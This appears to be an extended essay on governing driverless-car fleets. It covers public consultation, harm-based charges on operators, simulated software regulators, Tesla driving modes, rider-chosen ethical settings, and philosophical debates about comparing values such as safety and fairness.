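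At first, 38 percent of participants thought that careful and competent human driving, the standard in British law, was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars. Afterwards, 73 percent did. Much of the change seems to have come from the many participants who had taken the phrase to mean average driving and accepted the standard once they learned that it meant something better. The later figure therefore depends partly on how the organisers described the standard, and some participants still wanted a higher one.

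The workshops also showed differences that a national average would hide. Most drivers thought most people already drive carefully and competently, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. People in Norfolk wanted cars that could handle horses, farm machinery and narrow lanes. Of the 84 participants, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audits, and 16 chose injury and collision figures from cars in service. Participants objected to manufacturers judging their own cars.

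The researchers had trouble recruiting non-drivers in the countryside, partly because the trip to the venue in Norwich put people off. Some of those with the most to gain from a new form of transport were therefore the hardest to consult.

The government cited the workshops to support describing safe driving as a set of behaviours, though responses to its earlier call for evidence also supported this. It rejected one participant's suggestion of a numerical target. Because the law had already fixed the minimum standard, participants had more influence over how the government explained it than over how strict it was. Nobody asked them to weigh injuries against waiting times or fares. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations have no visible results.

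Recent studies of driverless cars have mostly collected people's views on the ride or the vehicle. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), which draws on interviews and the researchers' own rides, reports that users liked the consistency of robotaxis and the sense of control, but disliked their inflexibility and wanted to know more about what the cars were doing. *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers the signals that cars give to people outside. It notes that earlier design sessions with pedestrians were small and costly to run, and proposes crowdsourcing to reach more people. Such work can improve a fleet, but it doesn't settle policy questions such as how many empty cars should wait in an outlying district.

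### Whether being asked makes a policy legitimate

Himmelreich doubts that people's preferences could settle the matter even if everyone took part and answered honestly. Surveys can measure a disagreement, but how to resolve it is another moral question, and people disagree about that too. Some preferences are also unfair. Drivers may be more or less likely to stop for pedestrians depending on the pedestrians' race, age or gender, and a fleet shouldn't copy that. Majority support for a policy also doesn't automatically justify imposing it on everyone else. Whoever imposes it needs legitimate authority, which a company can't acquire just by running a survey.

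The food charity's results don't overcome this objection. Participants said the process was fair, but they had volunteered for it and helped write the rule. Their approval doesn't show that a family whose pantry received less food has good reason to accept the outcome.

A defender of participation could reply that the charity already had the authority to distribute its donations and chose to share it. On this view, participation can improve how an existing body uses its authority and doesn't have to create any. Himmelreich's position is compatible with this, since he lists stakeholder participation and public deliberation among the ways to democratise corporate decisions that affect people's safety or liberty.

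Himmelreich is more sceptical in a later paper, *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), which opposes involving more people directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimation, overlaps with existing institutions, takes resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

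The food charity's experience supports his point about resources. Its participants spent up to five individual sessions on a rule for one organisation, and volunteering there already required a car and free time. The British workshops better answer the charge of overlap. Their findings fed into a process that ends in Parliament, and showed ministers that many people misunderstood the proposed standard. The workshops arguably did what Himmelreich recommends, by improving an administrative decision without taking it away from the people accountable for it.

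In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider misconceived. A fair test would also compare participation with the likely alternative, which is an operator setting the weights alone. Residents haven't authorised that either, and the operator would know less about what they want.

Participation can also be valuable even when it doesn't improve results or legitimacy. When one company sets the terms on which everyone uses the streets, other people depend on its goodwill, even if it chooses well. Giving them a share of control makes the relationship more equal. This requires real power over the outcome, so a workshop whose findings officials can ignore would not be enough.

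People who share control can still have unfair preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation to policies that people could justify by principles everyone accepts. A city could then refuse to count a vote for cars that yield less often to some pedestrians because of their race. Somebody would still have to decide harder cases, such as whether to count a vote by most residents to keep the fleet's charging lots out of their own districts.

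## Leaving the choice to operators and riders and charging for harm

A vote still ends with one policy for everybody, including the people who voted against it. A city could instead let operators run their fleets and riders pick their rides as they choose, and charge them for the harm they do to other people.

The best argument for this approach is that operators and riders know things the city doesn't. An operator knows what it costs to keep ten cars waiting in an outlying district, and a rider knows whether she is late for a hospital appointment. The city wouldn't learn much by asking them, since an operator that wants a lenient rule has reason to exaggerate its costs. If a trip affected only the rider and the operator, the city would have little reason to interfere with it.

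Most trips also affect the driver behind, the residents of the street and the district the car has just left. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. An operator then avoids the harm wherever doing so costs less than the tax, and chooses how.

Suppose a city wants two operators to cut 10,000 empty miles a day between them. Each mile costs operator A $1 to cut and operator B $3. If the city orders each to cut 5,000, they spend $20,000. If it charges $2 for every empty mile, A cuts all 10,000 for $10,000, and B keeps driving and pays the charge. The city gets the same reduction at half the cost without learning either operator's cost per mile.

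This arrangement still needs a governance layer to measure each harm and put a price on it, but that layer doesn't have to choose a whole policy for the fleet.

### A software regulator above a Manhattan fleet

Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated such a charge in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*. Their simulated operator runs 850 driverless cars in 12 regions of southern Manhattan on a Friday afternoon and evening in September 2013. The trips, fares and driving times come from that day's taxi records, but the researchers raised demand by a fifth to allow for people who might switch from public transport.

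Every three minutes, the operator's software sets a fare level for each region, up to twice the historical fare, and decides how to spread the empty cars. It learned to maximise profit (fares minus running costs and penalties) over 20,000 simulated runs. Travellers choose between the fleet and public transport by comparing times and fares. Those who choose the fleet take the bus or subway instead if no car comes within six minutes.

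The researchers tested two penalties separately. In each three-minute step, a region costs the operator

*φ* × (trips offered) × max(*p* − 1.2, 0) for high fares, or

*φ* × max(0.6 − *s*, 0) for poor service.

Here *p* is the fare as a multiple of the historical one, *s* is the region's service rate and *φ* is the penalty level in dollars. With *φ* at 10, the operator pays $1 for offering a trip at 1.3 times the old fare. With *φ* at 200, it pays $20 every three minutes for serving half of a region's travellers instead of 60 percent. The denominator of the service rate includes everyone who wants to travel, even those who take the subway, so the operator can't meet the target by raising fares until fewer people request rides.

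Neither penalty quite fits Pigou's idea of charging for harm to bystanders. A high fare hurts the rider who pays it, and poor service hurts people who are less profitable to serve. The penalties limit a single operator's power and even out its service, so a regulator would have to defend the thresholds of 1.2 and 0.6 partly on grounds of fairness.

Fixed penalties on high fares worked well:

| Penalty level *φ* | $0 | $1 | $5 | $10 |
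|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travellers offered fares above the threshold | 22% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| Penalties paid | $0 | $230 | $170 | $28 |
| Operator's profit after penalties | $129,500 | $128,700 | $127,000 | $126,500 |
| Requests lost to long waits | 309 | 379 | 601 | 667 |

The strongest penalty brought in only $28 because the operator avoided it, so a city that wants a charge to change behaviour should not count on the revenue. The operator's prices may have changed partly because of how its software learned. At the two lower penalty levels, the operator would have earned slightly more by keeping its old prices and paying the penalty. Kügler and colleagues suspect that heavy penalties early in training made the software too cautious.

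### How lower fares turned into longer waits

Travellers as a group were $6,700 better off under the strongest penalty, counting both time and money. But more than twice as many gave up waiting for a car, because lower fares attracted more riders and about 97 percent of the fleet was already busy between 7 and 9 p.m.

Suppose 120 people in one region want a ride and 100 cars are free. If the fare is high, 20 of them take the subway immediately. If it is lower, all 120 ask for a car, and the last 20 wait six minutes before taking the subway. Either way, 20 people go without a car. A high fare gives the cars to those who will pay most, while a queue gives them to those who asked first, which may be fairer to people with little money. However, the operator keeps the extra fare, whereas nobody gains from the time spent in the queue.

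In the early afternoon, when well over half the fleet was idle, high fares mostly moved money from riders to the operator. A city could therefore cap fares at a lower level in quiet hours than in busy ones. The study applied the same threshold all day, and some evening travellers ended up worse off, often in regions where travellers were already doing badly.

### Penalties that change with the traffic

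For poor service, the researchers also let a second program adjust the penalty in each region every hour. This regulator sees the service rates and its own earlier penalties, but not the operator's prices or queues. Over each hour it receives the reward

*R* = −Σ(shortfall ÷ 0.6 + *λ* × penalty level ÷ 200),

where the sum runs over the 12 regions and the hour's 20 steps. The shortfall is how far a region's service rate lies below 0.6, and the weight *λ* says how reluctant the regulator should be to impose penalties. A region 6 percentage points short of the target costs the regulator 0.1 per step. A penalty of $100 costs it half of *λ*, which is 0.05 if *λ* is 0.1. The formula counts penalty levels instead of payments because an operator that complies pays nothing, however harsh the threat, and the regulator would then have no reason to look for the mildest penalty that works.

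| | Average penalty level | Service rate | Regions below target | Operator's profit after penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No penalties | $0 | 73% | 26% | $129,500 |
| *λ* = 1 | $4 | 74% | 24% | $125,600 |
| *λ* = 0.1 | $22 | 78% | 19% | $124,000 |
| *λ* = 0.05 | $47 | 79% | 19% | $125,100 |
| *λ* = 0.01 | $177 | 81% | 16% | $117,400 |

With *λ* at 0.1, adaptive penalties raised the regulator's reward by 15.6 percent over a fixed penalty. The average penalty was the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from smaller shortfalls, and the practical difference was modest. Calculated back from the formula, the average shortfall was about 4.5 percentage points under adaptive penalties, 5.5 under the fixed one and 6.8 with none. Travellers gained about $4,800 from the switch to adaptive penalties and the operator lost about $3,500. Part of that loss may come from how the researchers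 chose the software to test. They kept the most profitable operator under fixed penalties but the pair that did best for the regulator under adaptive ones.

Adapting the penalty didn't help at the extreme values of *λ*. With *λ* at 1, the regulator did best by imposing no penalties, and with *λ* at 0.01, a constant maximum penalty did slightly better than the adaptive one. This system also relies on a weight, because choosing *λ* means deciding how much operator profit to give up for better service.

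Shortages persisted in the evening under every setting. The learned regulator set its highest penalties in the early afternoon, when the operator had idle cars to send, and its lowest in the evening peak, when the operator had almost none. Raising the target from 70 to 80 percent more than doubled the penalties the operator paid, but the service rate stayed at 80 percent because the operator still had almost no idle cars in the evening peak.

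Easing the penalty in the evening makes sense if the fleet can't grow. But in a real city, an operator that can't avoid the penalty today might buy more cars to avoid it next year. When the operator in the model had 1,250 cars, the share of regions below the target fell from 19 to 9 percent. The operator's profit also rose, but the model counts the cost of a car only when it moves, so the study doesn't show whether the extra cars would pay for themselves.

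Outlying districts could respond very differently from southern Manhattan, which has many bus and subway lines. Every simulated traveller could use public transport instead, and all earned the same wage. The simulation also had only one operator, so no competitor could undercut its fares. The penalties made rides cheaper, which drew people away from public transport, and no charge covered this side effect. The fleet's share of travellers rose from 73 to 77 percent under the strictest limit on fares.

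### When several operators share a city

When there are several operators, a regulator also has to work out which of them is responsible for a poorly served district. Tan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *REALISM*, studied this problem with data on about 630,000 electric scooter trips run by three companies in Chicago. Their software regulator gives each company a positive or negative financial score based on how much the company contributed to the city's goals.

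They measure contributions by the Shapley value, which averages what an operator adds over every order in which the operators could have arrived. Suppose operator A alone would serve 40 percent of a district's requests, B alone would serve 30 percent, and the two together would serve 60 percent because they overlap. A adds 40 points if it arrives first and 30 if it arrives second, so its value is 35. B's value is 25, and the two values add up to the 60 percent they serve together.

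In simulation, this scheme spread scooters at least 40 percent more evenly than the competing methods and met at least 1.8 percent more demand. Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that made each company move half its fleet into priority areas. The spread improved only slightly, and the companies lost 2.6 to 4.4 percent of their net revenue. These results support using financial incentives rather than telling operators where to put vehicles. But the model assumes that riders never switch companies, so it leaves out the pressure competition would add.

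### A charge on the four policies

In the four-policy example, let efficiency stand in for the operator's profit. The city charges the operator *c* points of profit for every point by which fairness falls below 60. If *E* is a policy's efficiency and *F* its fairness, the operator is left with

*E* − *c* × max(60 − *F*, 0).

| Policy | Points below 60 | No charge | *c* = 1 | *c* = 1.5 | *c* = 2 |
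|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | 30 | **90** | **60** | 45 | 30 |
| Balanced | 5 | 59 | 54 | **51.5** | 49 |
| Coverage-first | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| Caution-first | 10 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The operator chooses Speed-first up to a charge of 1.24, where 90 − 30*c* equals 59 − 5*c*. It then prefers Balanced up to 1.8 and Coverage-first at any higher charge.

Balanced can be the operator's best choice here, though it can't be under any fixed weights, because the charge stops once fairness reaches 60. In effect, fairness has a weight of *c* up to 60 and none beyond it, so Coverage-first's extra 30 points don't reduce the charge. If the city instead paid the operator *c* for every point of fairness, the operator would switch straight from Speed-first to Coverage-first at about 0.67 and never choose Balanced.

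At any charge above 1.8, the result is the same as with a fairness floor of 60. The two methods differ when the city is wrong about the operator's profit. Suppose Speed-first is actually worth 110 to the operator. At a charge of 1.9, which the city expects to produce Coverage-first, the operator keeps running Speed-first and pays 57 points. The worst-served district gets no better service, though the city could spend the money there. A floor would have forced the operator to change policy, whatever the cost. So a city should prefer a floor where falling short would be intolerable, and a charge where it mainly worries about imposing a cost it can't observe.

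Charges on several harms can also together change a choice that no single charge would. Suppose the city adds a charge for each point of safety below 70. At 0.8 a point, neither charge alone would move the operator from Speed-first. Both together reduce Speed-first to 50, below Balanced at 55, so the operator switches to Balanced. A city that tried the charges one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither worked.

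### Riders who choose how the car drives

Riders could also choose the driving style and pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a faster style saves a rider two minutes and adds a one in 10 million chance of killing someone outside the car. At the US Department of Transportation's prices for deaths and travel time, the extra risk costs $1.37 and the two minutes are worth about 73 cents. Most riders would therefore keep the slower style, though someone about to miss a flight might pay for the faster one.

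The scheme lets riders choose and makes them take other people into account. But it makes it easier for rich riders to endanger others, since $1.37 means less to them. Nobody can currently estimate the added risk of a driving style anywhere near that precisely.

Tesla already lets US owners choose among driving modes, from Sloth to Mad Max, without any such charge. The modes are part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, so the owner must stay at the wheel, ready to take over. According to the update notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next mode down.

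Choosing a mode gives owners only limited control. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in 2025 Tesla replaced the owner-set maximum speed with five modes that fix speed and style together. An owner who wants brisk lane changes but no speeding can't choose that combination. Updates also change how a mode drives. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes stayed below the limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company has no plans to bring the speed setting back.

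American authorities have mostly said that the driver is responsible. When Tesla's Mad Max driver assistance mode appeared, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the company for information and said that the driver must obey traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* describes a driver whom police stopped in August 2026 for going 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone. He blamed the software, but the police told him he was still legally responsible.

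European regulators disagree about whether that answer is enough. Tesla doesn't offer the five modes there, but drivers can set a "speed offset" that lets the car exceed the limit by a margin they choose. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). An Estonian official shared the concern but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver has ultimate responsibility. The Dutch regulator, RDW, which approved the system first, takes the same view of the driver's role in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

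The system's ability to match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the limit is also in dispute. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, notes that this departs from current law. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) argues that the offset breaches both UN and EU rules, and wants governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Governments may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

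People outside the car have the most at stake in this dispute. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that, in a Belgian road-safety group's test around Brussels, the system broke the limit in most 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where that was illegal. The cyclists had no say in the car's setting, though the test doesn't show how often such driving causes injuries.

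*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition about Tesla's driverless cars, which affects about 1,000 vehicles. If the claims are true, the company has to be responsible, because the cars have no drivers to blame. A robotaxi rider who picks a fast mode for ten minutes doesn't control the car as a driver would and has no duty to watch the road. A city that lets riders choose a driving style would therefore do better to hold the operator liable and let it offer only styles that obey the law and meet the safety floor.

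### The ethical knob

The most controversial proposal would let riders decide whom a car protects when it can't avoid a crash. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. They argue that many people might refuse to ride in driverless cars if the law required every car to treat all lives equally, and that if manufacturers chose instead, they would compete for customers by protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense.

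On the continuous version of the dial, the rider picks a weight *x* for a passenger's life, which leaves 1 − *x* for the life of someone outside. Let *P* be the chance that swerving kills the passenger and *Q* the chance that going straight kills the other person. The car swerves if

*xP* < (1 − *x*)*Q*.

A rider who sets *x* to 0.6 counts a passenger's life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.9, the weighted risk is 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the pedestrian, so the car swerves. If *Q* drops to 0.7, the pedestrian's figure falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. With *x* at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10 percent risk.

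The legal argument for the dial rests on the defence of necessity, under which courts may excuse a driver who kills someone to save her own life. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, so the defence may not apply, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system could accept a program that kills several people to save one. The dial returns the decision to somebody whose own life is at stake. But they think the excuse should have limits, and want lawmakers or courts to decide how selfish a setting can be. A manufacturer whose dial exceeded that limit would share the liability.

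They also expect riders who choose selfish settings to pay more for insurance, which would work as a charge for harm. That suits people who own their cars. Robotaxi riders don't insure the car, so the operator would have to ask each passenger before a short trip how much a stranger's life should count, then add the cost to the fare.

Germany restricts such choices by law. In an unavoidable crash, a car may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The paper *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law doesn't define these characteristics, which leaves some doubt about whether being a passenger counts as one.

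### Why free choice can leave everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that everyone would be better off if the law imposed one setting that minimises harm. They reasoned that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Pan (2022), a student presentation in *Autonomous cars*, gives the numbers from their example. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. On average, one person dies in a dilemma under the imposed setting, and 1.5 die if every car protects its own passengers. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. Cars that minimise deaths always save the pair, so one person dies. If both cars protect their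 own passengers and chance decides who survives, one or two people die with equal probability.

To fill in the mixed cases, assume that chance also decides whenever neither car gives way. One rider's risk of dying in such a crash is then:

| The rider's own car | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its passengers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Protects its passengers | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

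The selfish setting lowers the rider's risk in both columns, and in one it halves it. So everyone chooses it, and everyone's risk is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 3. A law requiring the other setting would make all of them safer.

The main reply is that more people might use driverless cars if they could choose the settings. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, survey respondents in the UK and Japan were less willing to buy a driverless car when any one setting was compulsory. The paper concludes that personal settings may save more lives, at least at first, by getting more people out of cars with human drivers. The economic model in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) has the same trade-off between minimising harm in a crash and persuading people to adopt safer cars.

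A small change in how many people ride in driverless cars can matter more than a large change in the cars' ethical settings. Suppose a city would have 100 road deaths a year if everyone drove, 20 if everyone rode in driverless cars with a compulsory setting, and 22 if everyone rode in them with personal settings. If half the population accepts the compulsory setting, there are 60 deaths. Personal settings would lead to fewer deaths if they raised the number of riders by about 3 percent. If nearly everyone would ride anyway, the compulsory setting saves more lives.

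Surveys about buying a car may be a poor guide to robotaxis, however, since most people probably choose a ride by its price and waiting time. An operator that controls every car on the road also has no reason to protect one car's riders at the expense of another's. The dilemma would return if rival fleets attracted riders by promising to protect them first, and a common rule would then benefit the companies' own customers.

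*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory ethics settings and argues that cars should have none. Even without them, a car's speed and following distance would affect who gets hurt. These choices probably matter more than the rare crash in which a car can choose whom to hit, and they can follow the same pattern as the table above. Each rider might gain from a more assertive car, but all riders would be safer if nobody had one.

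### People who never agreed to the risk

The table covers people who are sometimes protected by a selfish car and sometimes endangered by one. A pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car only faces the danger. A compulsory setting takes away other people's power to put their own safety first, while this pedestrian gives up nothing.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, holds that ideally anyone whom an action harms, or might harm, should consent to it. To give valid consent, a person must agree freely and visibly, with true beliefs about what the action involves. A passer-by walking to the shops has not met these conditions. Living in the city is almost meaningless as tacit consent to the risk, because residents who object are counted the same as those who agree.

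Riders' consent can also be weak. Singh notes that people accept whatever terms an app presents because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate. A rider who taps "agree" has hardly weighed the risks to herself, and she has no right to accept risks on behalf of the cyclist in the next lane.

But a literal requirement that everyone consent would let any resident veto every car, including human-driven ones. A city has to allow some risk without each resident's permission. It can limit that risk by setting a minimum safety standard that no rider can pay to avoid, and let people choose freely among options that meet it. The city's legal authority determines whether it has the right to accept the remaining risk on residents' behalf.

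Charges can deal with part of what is left, but only if the money goes to the right people. Pigou's tax gives an operator a reason to do less harm whether or not the victims receive any of the revenue. Residents of a district whose streets carry the extra traffic might prefer to have the money spent there, and a payment to the treasury doesn't compensate an injured cyclist who has a claim. Money can make up for a ten-minute delay fairly well, but it does much less for someone who loses a leg and can do nothing for a pedestrian killed because a ride was faster.

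## Whether these goods can be compared at all

Charges, weights and published prices all put a rate on one good in terms of another. Critics object that no such rate is correct, because the goods can't be compared. This objection can mean three things, and a city that accepts one of them doesn't have to accept the rest:

- Safety, fairness and the other goods have no common unit, so nobody can say how many minutes an injury is worth. Goods like these are incommensurable.
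- Nobody can rank certain policies, because neither is better and they aren't equally good either.
- Certain exchanges are wrong, even if everyone can see which outcome is better.

People can often rank things without a common unit of measurement. According to Boot (2017), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worried about the lack of a scale for measuring different contributions to the common good. But Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that a lifetime's achievement adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. Likewise, a city needs no common unit to reject a policy that would save each rider a second but kill a hundred pedestrians.

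Whether an exchange is wrong is also a separate question from whether the goods can be compared. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Chang asks whether a true friend would have to refuse money for the friendship, and separately whether friendship and money are comparable. Germany's ban on offsetting victims applies even though two deaths are clearly worse than one, which shows that an exchange can be forbidden even when the outcomes are comparable. According to *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, defenders of incommensurability have failed to persuade courts mainly because they overlook that it comes in two types, only one of which is the lack of a suitable metric.

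### The small-improvement argument

The most disputed claim is that nobody can rank certain policies. Its best-known defence is the small-improvement argument. Suppose an official has studied Coverage-first and Caution-first at length.

1. She judges that neither is better overall. Coverage-first scores 40 points higher on fairness and Caution-first 25 points higher on safety.
2. An engineer raises Coverage-first's efficiency from 50 to 51 and changes nothing else. The new version is better than the old one.
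3. She still doesn't think the new version is better than Caution-first.
4. If the old version and Caution-first had been equally good, anything better than the old version would also have been better than Caution-first.
5. So the two original policies are not equally good, and neither is better.

A weighted sum cannot produce this result. For example, if safety has 2.8 times the weight of each other good, the two policies tie at 67 points, and the extra point of efficiency breaks the tie.

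An official may find neither of two policies better because neither is, and not because she can't tell which one is. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, supports this with a choice between coffee and tea. A drinker may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier when the tea is slightly more fragrant. She isn't missing any information, because she is the authority on what tastes good to her.

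Nobody has that kind of authority over what is best for a city. Chang extends the argument to a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and judges neither more talented, but officials rarely know that much about a fleet. Some of their difficulty choosing may come from poor forecasts of crashes and ridership. They could check by asking whether they would still be torn if every forecast were certain.

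Another reply is that "better for the city" is vague, like "bald". If so, the claim that the improved Coverage-first is better than Caution-first may be neither true nor false. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way.

### Incomparable or on a par

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepted the argument and concluded that such options are incomparable. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where there are good reasons for each and so either choice is justified. On his view, a city would also be justified in picking either Coverage-first or Caution-first.

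Raz also thought that simply wanting an option can make it rational to choose it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that this either counts the desire twice or changes the question. Suppose a mayor breaks the deadlock because she wants gentle cars. If that desire was relevant, she should already have counted it when she compared the policies, and if it wasn't, it shouldn't decide between them now.

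Chang herself thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. She argues for this by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart.

The same argument works for fleets. Coverage-first could lose one point at a time, on one criterion or another, until it served almost nobody. That version would be clearly worse than Caution-first, and therefore comparable with it. If a one-point change can't make comparable policies incomparable, then Caution-first is comparable with every version in the series, including the original. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on vagueness. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something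 else, but removing enough grains does.

The dispute affects how a policy may be chosen. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that when options are incomparable, or it is indeterminate which is better, nothing about them rules out tossing a coin. But she thinks that being on a par never makes a coin toss permissible. The chooser can instead commit to one option, which she thinks creates a new reason for choosing it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often unfitting when the choice is grave. Choosing a fleet policy that affects who gets hurt is closer to a grave choice.

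Elizabeth Anderson asks why anyone should compare the overall worth of such goods. In her example, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that in ordinary moral thinking, the woman would consider what she owes her mother and her friend, not which of them is worth more. Officials could similarly ask what they owe cyclists and an outlying district. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, Cass Sunstein likewise holds that people value things in ways that don't reduce to one larger value, but he distinguishes this from the claim that there is no single metric.

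Chang replies to Anderson that some comparisons have to be made. One of her examples is Ford's choice between designs for the Pinto, one of which would save $100 million. A city with a limited number of cars faces a similar choice. Asking what it owes each group can help it set minimum standards, but several policies may meet them all.

### Whether choices reveal a ranking

Economists can reply that officials do choose, and that their choices show what they prefer. If a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges would have cost the same, an economist infers that she prefers the first basket.

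Wang points out that this inference assumes the shopper either prefers one basket or is indifferent, which is the point in dispute. Someone who books Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or been torn and then made up her mind, and the booking doesn't show which.

The same goes for the rates that economists infer from a city's choices, such as Speed-first over Caution-first. They would infer the same rate if the city had picked Speed-first by tossing a coin. The rate describes the decision and need not measure any value that officials held beforehand. An analyst who used it to set next year's dispatch rules might be treating an arbitrary choice as the public's considered view.

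Economists can defend consistent rates without claiming that every collective decision has a best answer. *No best answer?* notes that people often attribute that claim to advocates of cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example, relaxing the left-turn ban and tightening the storm rule prevented nine injuries with no loss of time, which is an improvement whatever an hour is worth. So even a city that thinks no rate is correct has good reason to pick one and use it for every rule that trades time against injuries.

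### How a series of swaps can leave a city worse off

Without a complete ranking, a city could also make itself worse off through a series of switches that each seem reasonable. Suppose it runs Coverage-first, and the council compares it with Caution-first, finds neither policy better, and switches. Later the council reconsiders the engineer's fifth policy, which scores 30 points higher than Caution-first on fairness and 30 lower on safety. The council finds this choice hard too, and switches again.

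The city has exchanged Coverage-first for a policy that is worse in every column, though neither switch looked like a mistake. It might now pay to return to Coverage-first and then make the same switches again. Philosophers call a chooser who can be led through this cycle a money pump.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such cases to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, including the axiom that requires a complete ranking. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* replies that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. The council, for instance, goes wrong only because it ignores what it has already given up. It could refuse any policy that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the fifth policy but still allows the switch from Coverage-first to Caution-first.

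A city could also pick one acceptable plan at the outset and stick to it, an approach that comes up in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. From then on it would behave as if it had a complete ranking. In a sense this brings the weights back, but the city has chosen them and needn't claim that they were correct all along.

Elected councils change, however, and a new one may reject its predecessor's priorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome sees nothing irrational in ending up worse off this way, as long as the chooser disowns the earlier decision. It would be puzzling only if the chooser endorsed both decisions. If each council writes down its reasons, the next one can tell whether it is disowning a decision or has forgotten it, but residents have to live with the worse policy either way.

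### Choosing without exact weights

Officials who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits to them. Suppose they agree only that a point of safety on the published scales counts at least as much as a point of any other good. Many sets of weights satisfy this, and the city can keep under consideration every policy that comes out best under at least one of them.

| Policy | Safety alone | Safety and efficiency equally | Safety and fairness equally |
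|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | 50 | **70** | 40 |
| Coverage-first | 70 | 60 | **80** |
| Caution-first | **95** | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Balanced | 71 | 65 | 63 |

Three policies remain. The agreement sounds demanding, but it has ruled nothing out, because Balanced could never win under any weights anyway.

Suppose officials also agree that efficiency doesn't outweigh fairness. Moving from Speed-first to Coverage-first loses 40 points of efficiency but gains 60 of fairness, loses 20 of autonomy but gains 20 of safety, and gains 40 of long-term well-being. Under the agreed limits on the weights, Coverage-first never scores below Speed-first, so the city can drop Speed-first without assigning exact weights.

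The city then has to choose between Coverage-first and Caution-first, and further calculation won't help unless officials agree on more about how the goods compare. Otherwise they need a procedure, such as a council vote after a public hearing. They should settle the procedure before they know which policies will remain, since different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. They should then record the reason for their choice. For example, residents can dispute "We put the worst-served district first because it has no bus", and a later council can check it.

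Wang suggests building a similar test into software. The system would score the options using several models with slightly different weights, and would treat a choice as settled only if every model produced the same ranking. If the rankings differ, and still differ after a small improvement to one option, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's acceptable rankings to the members of a jury.

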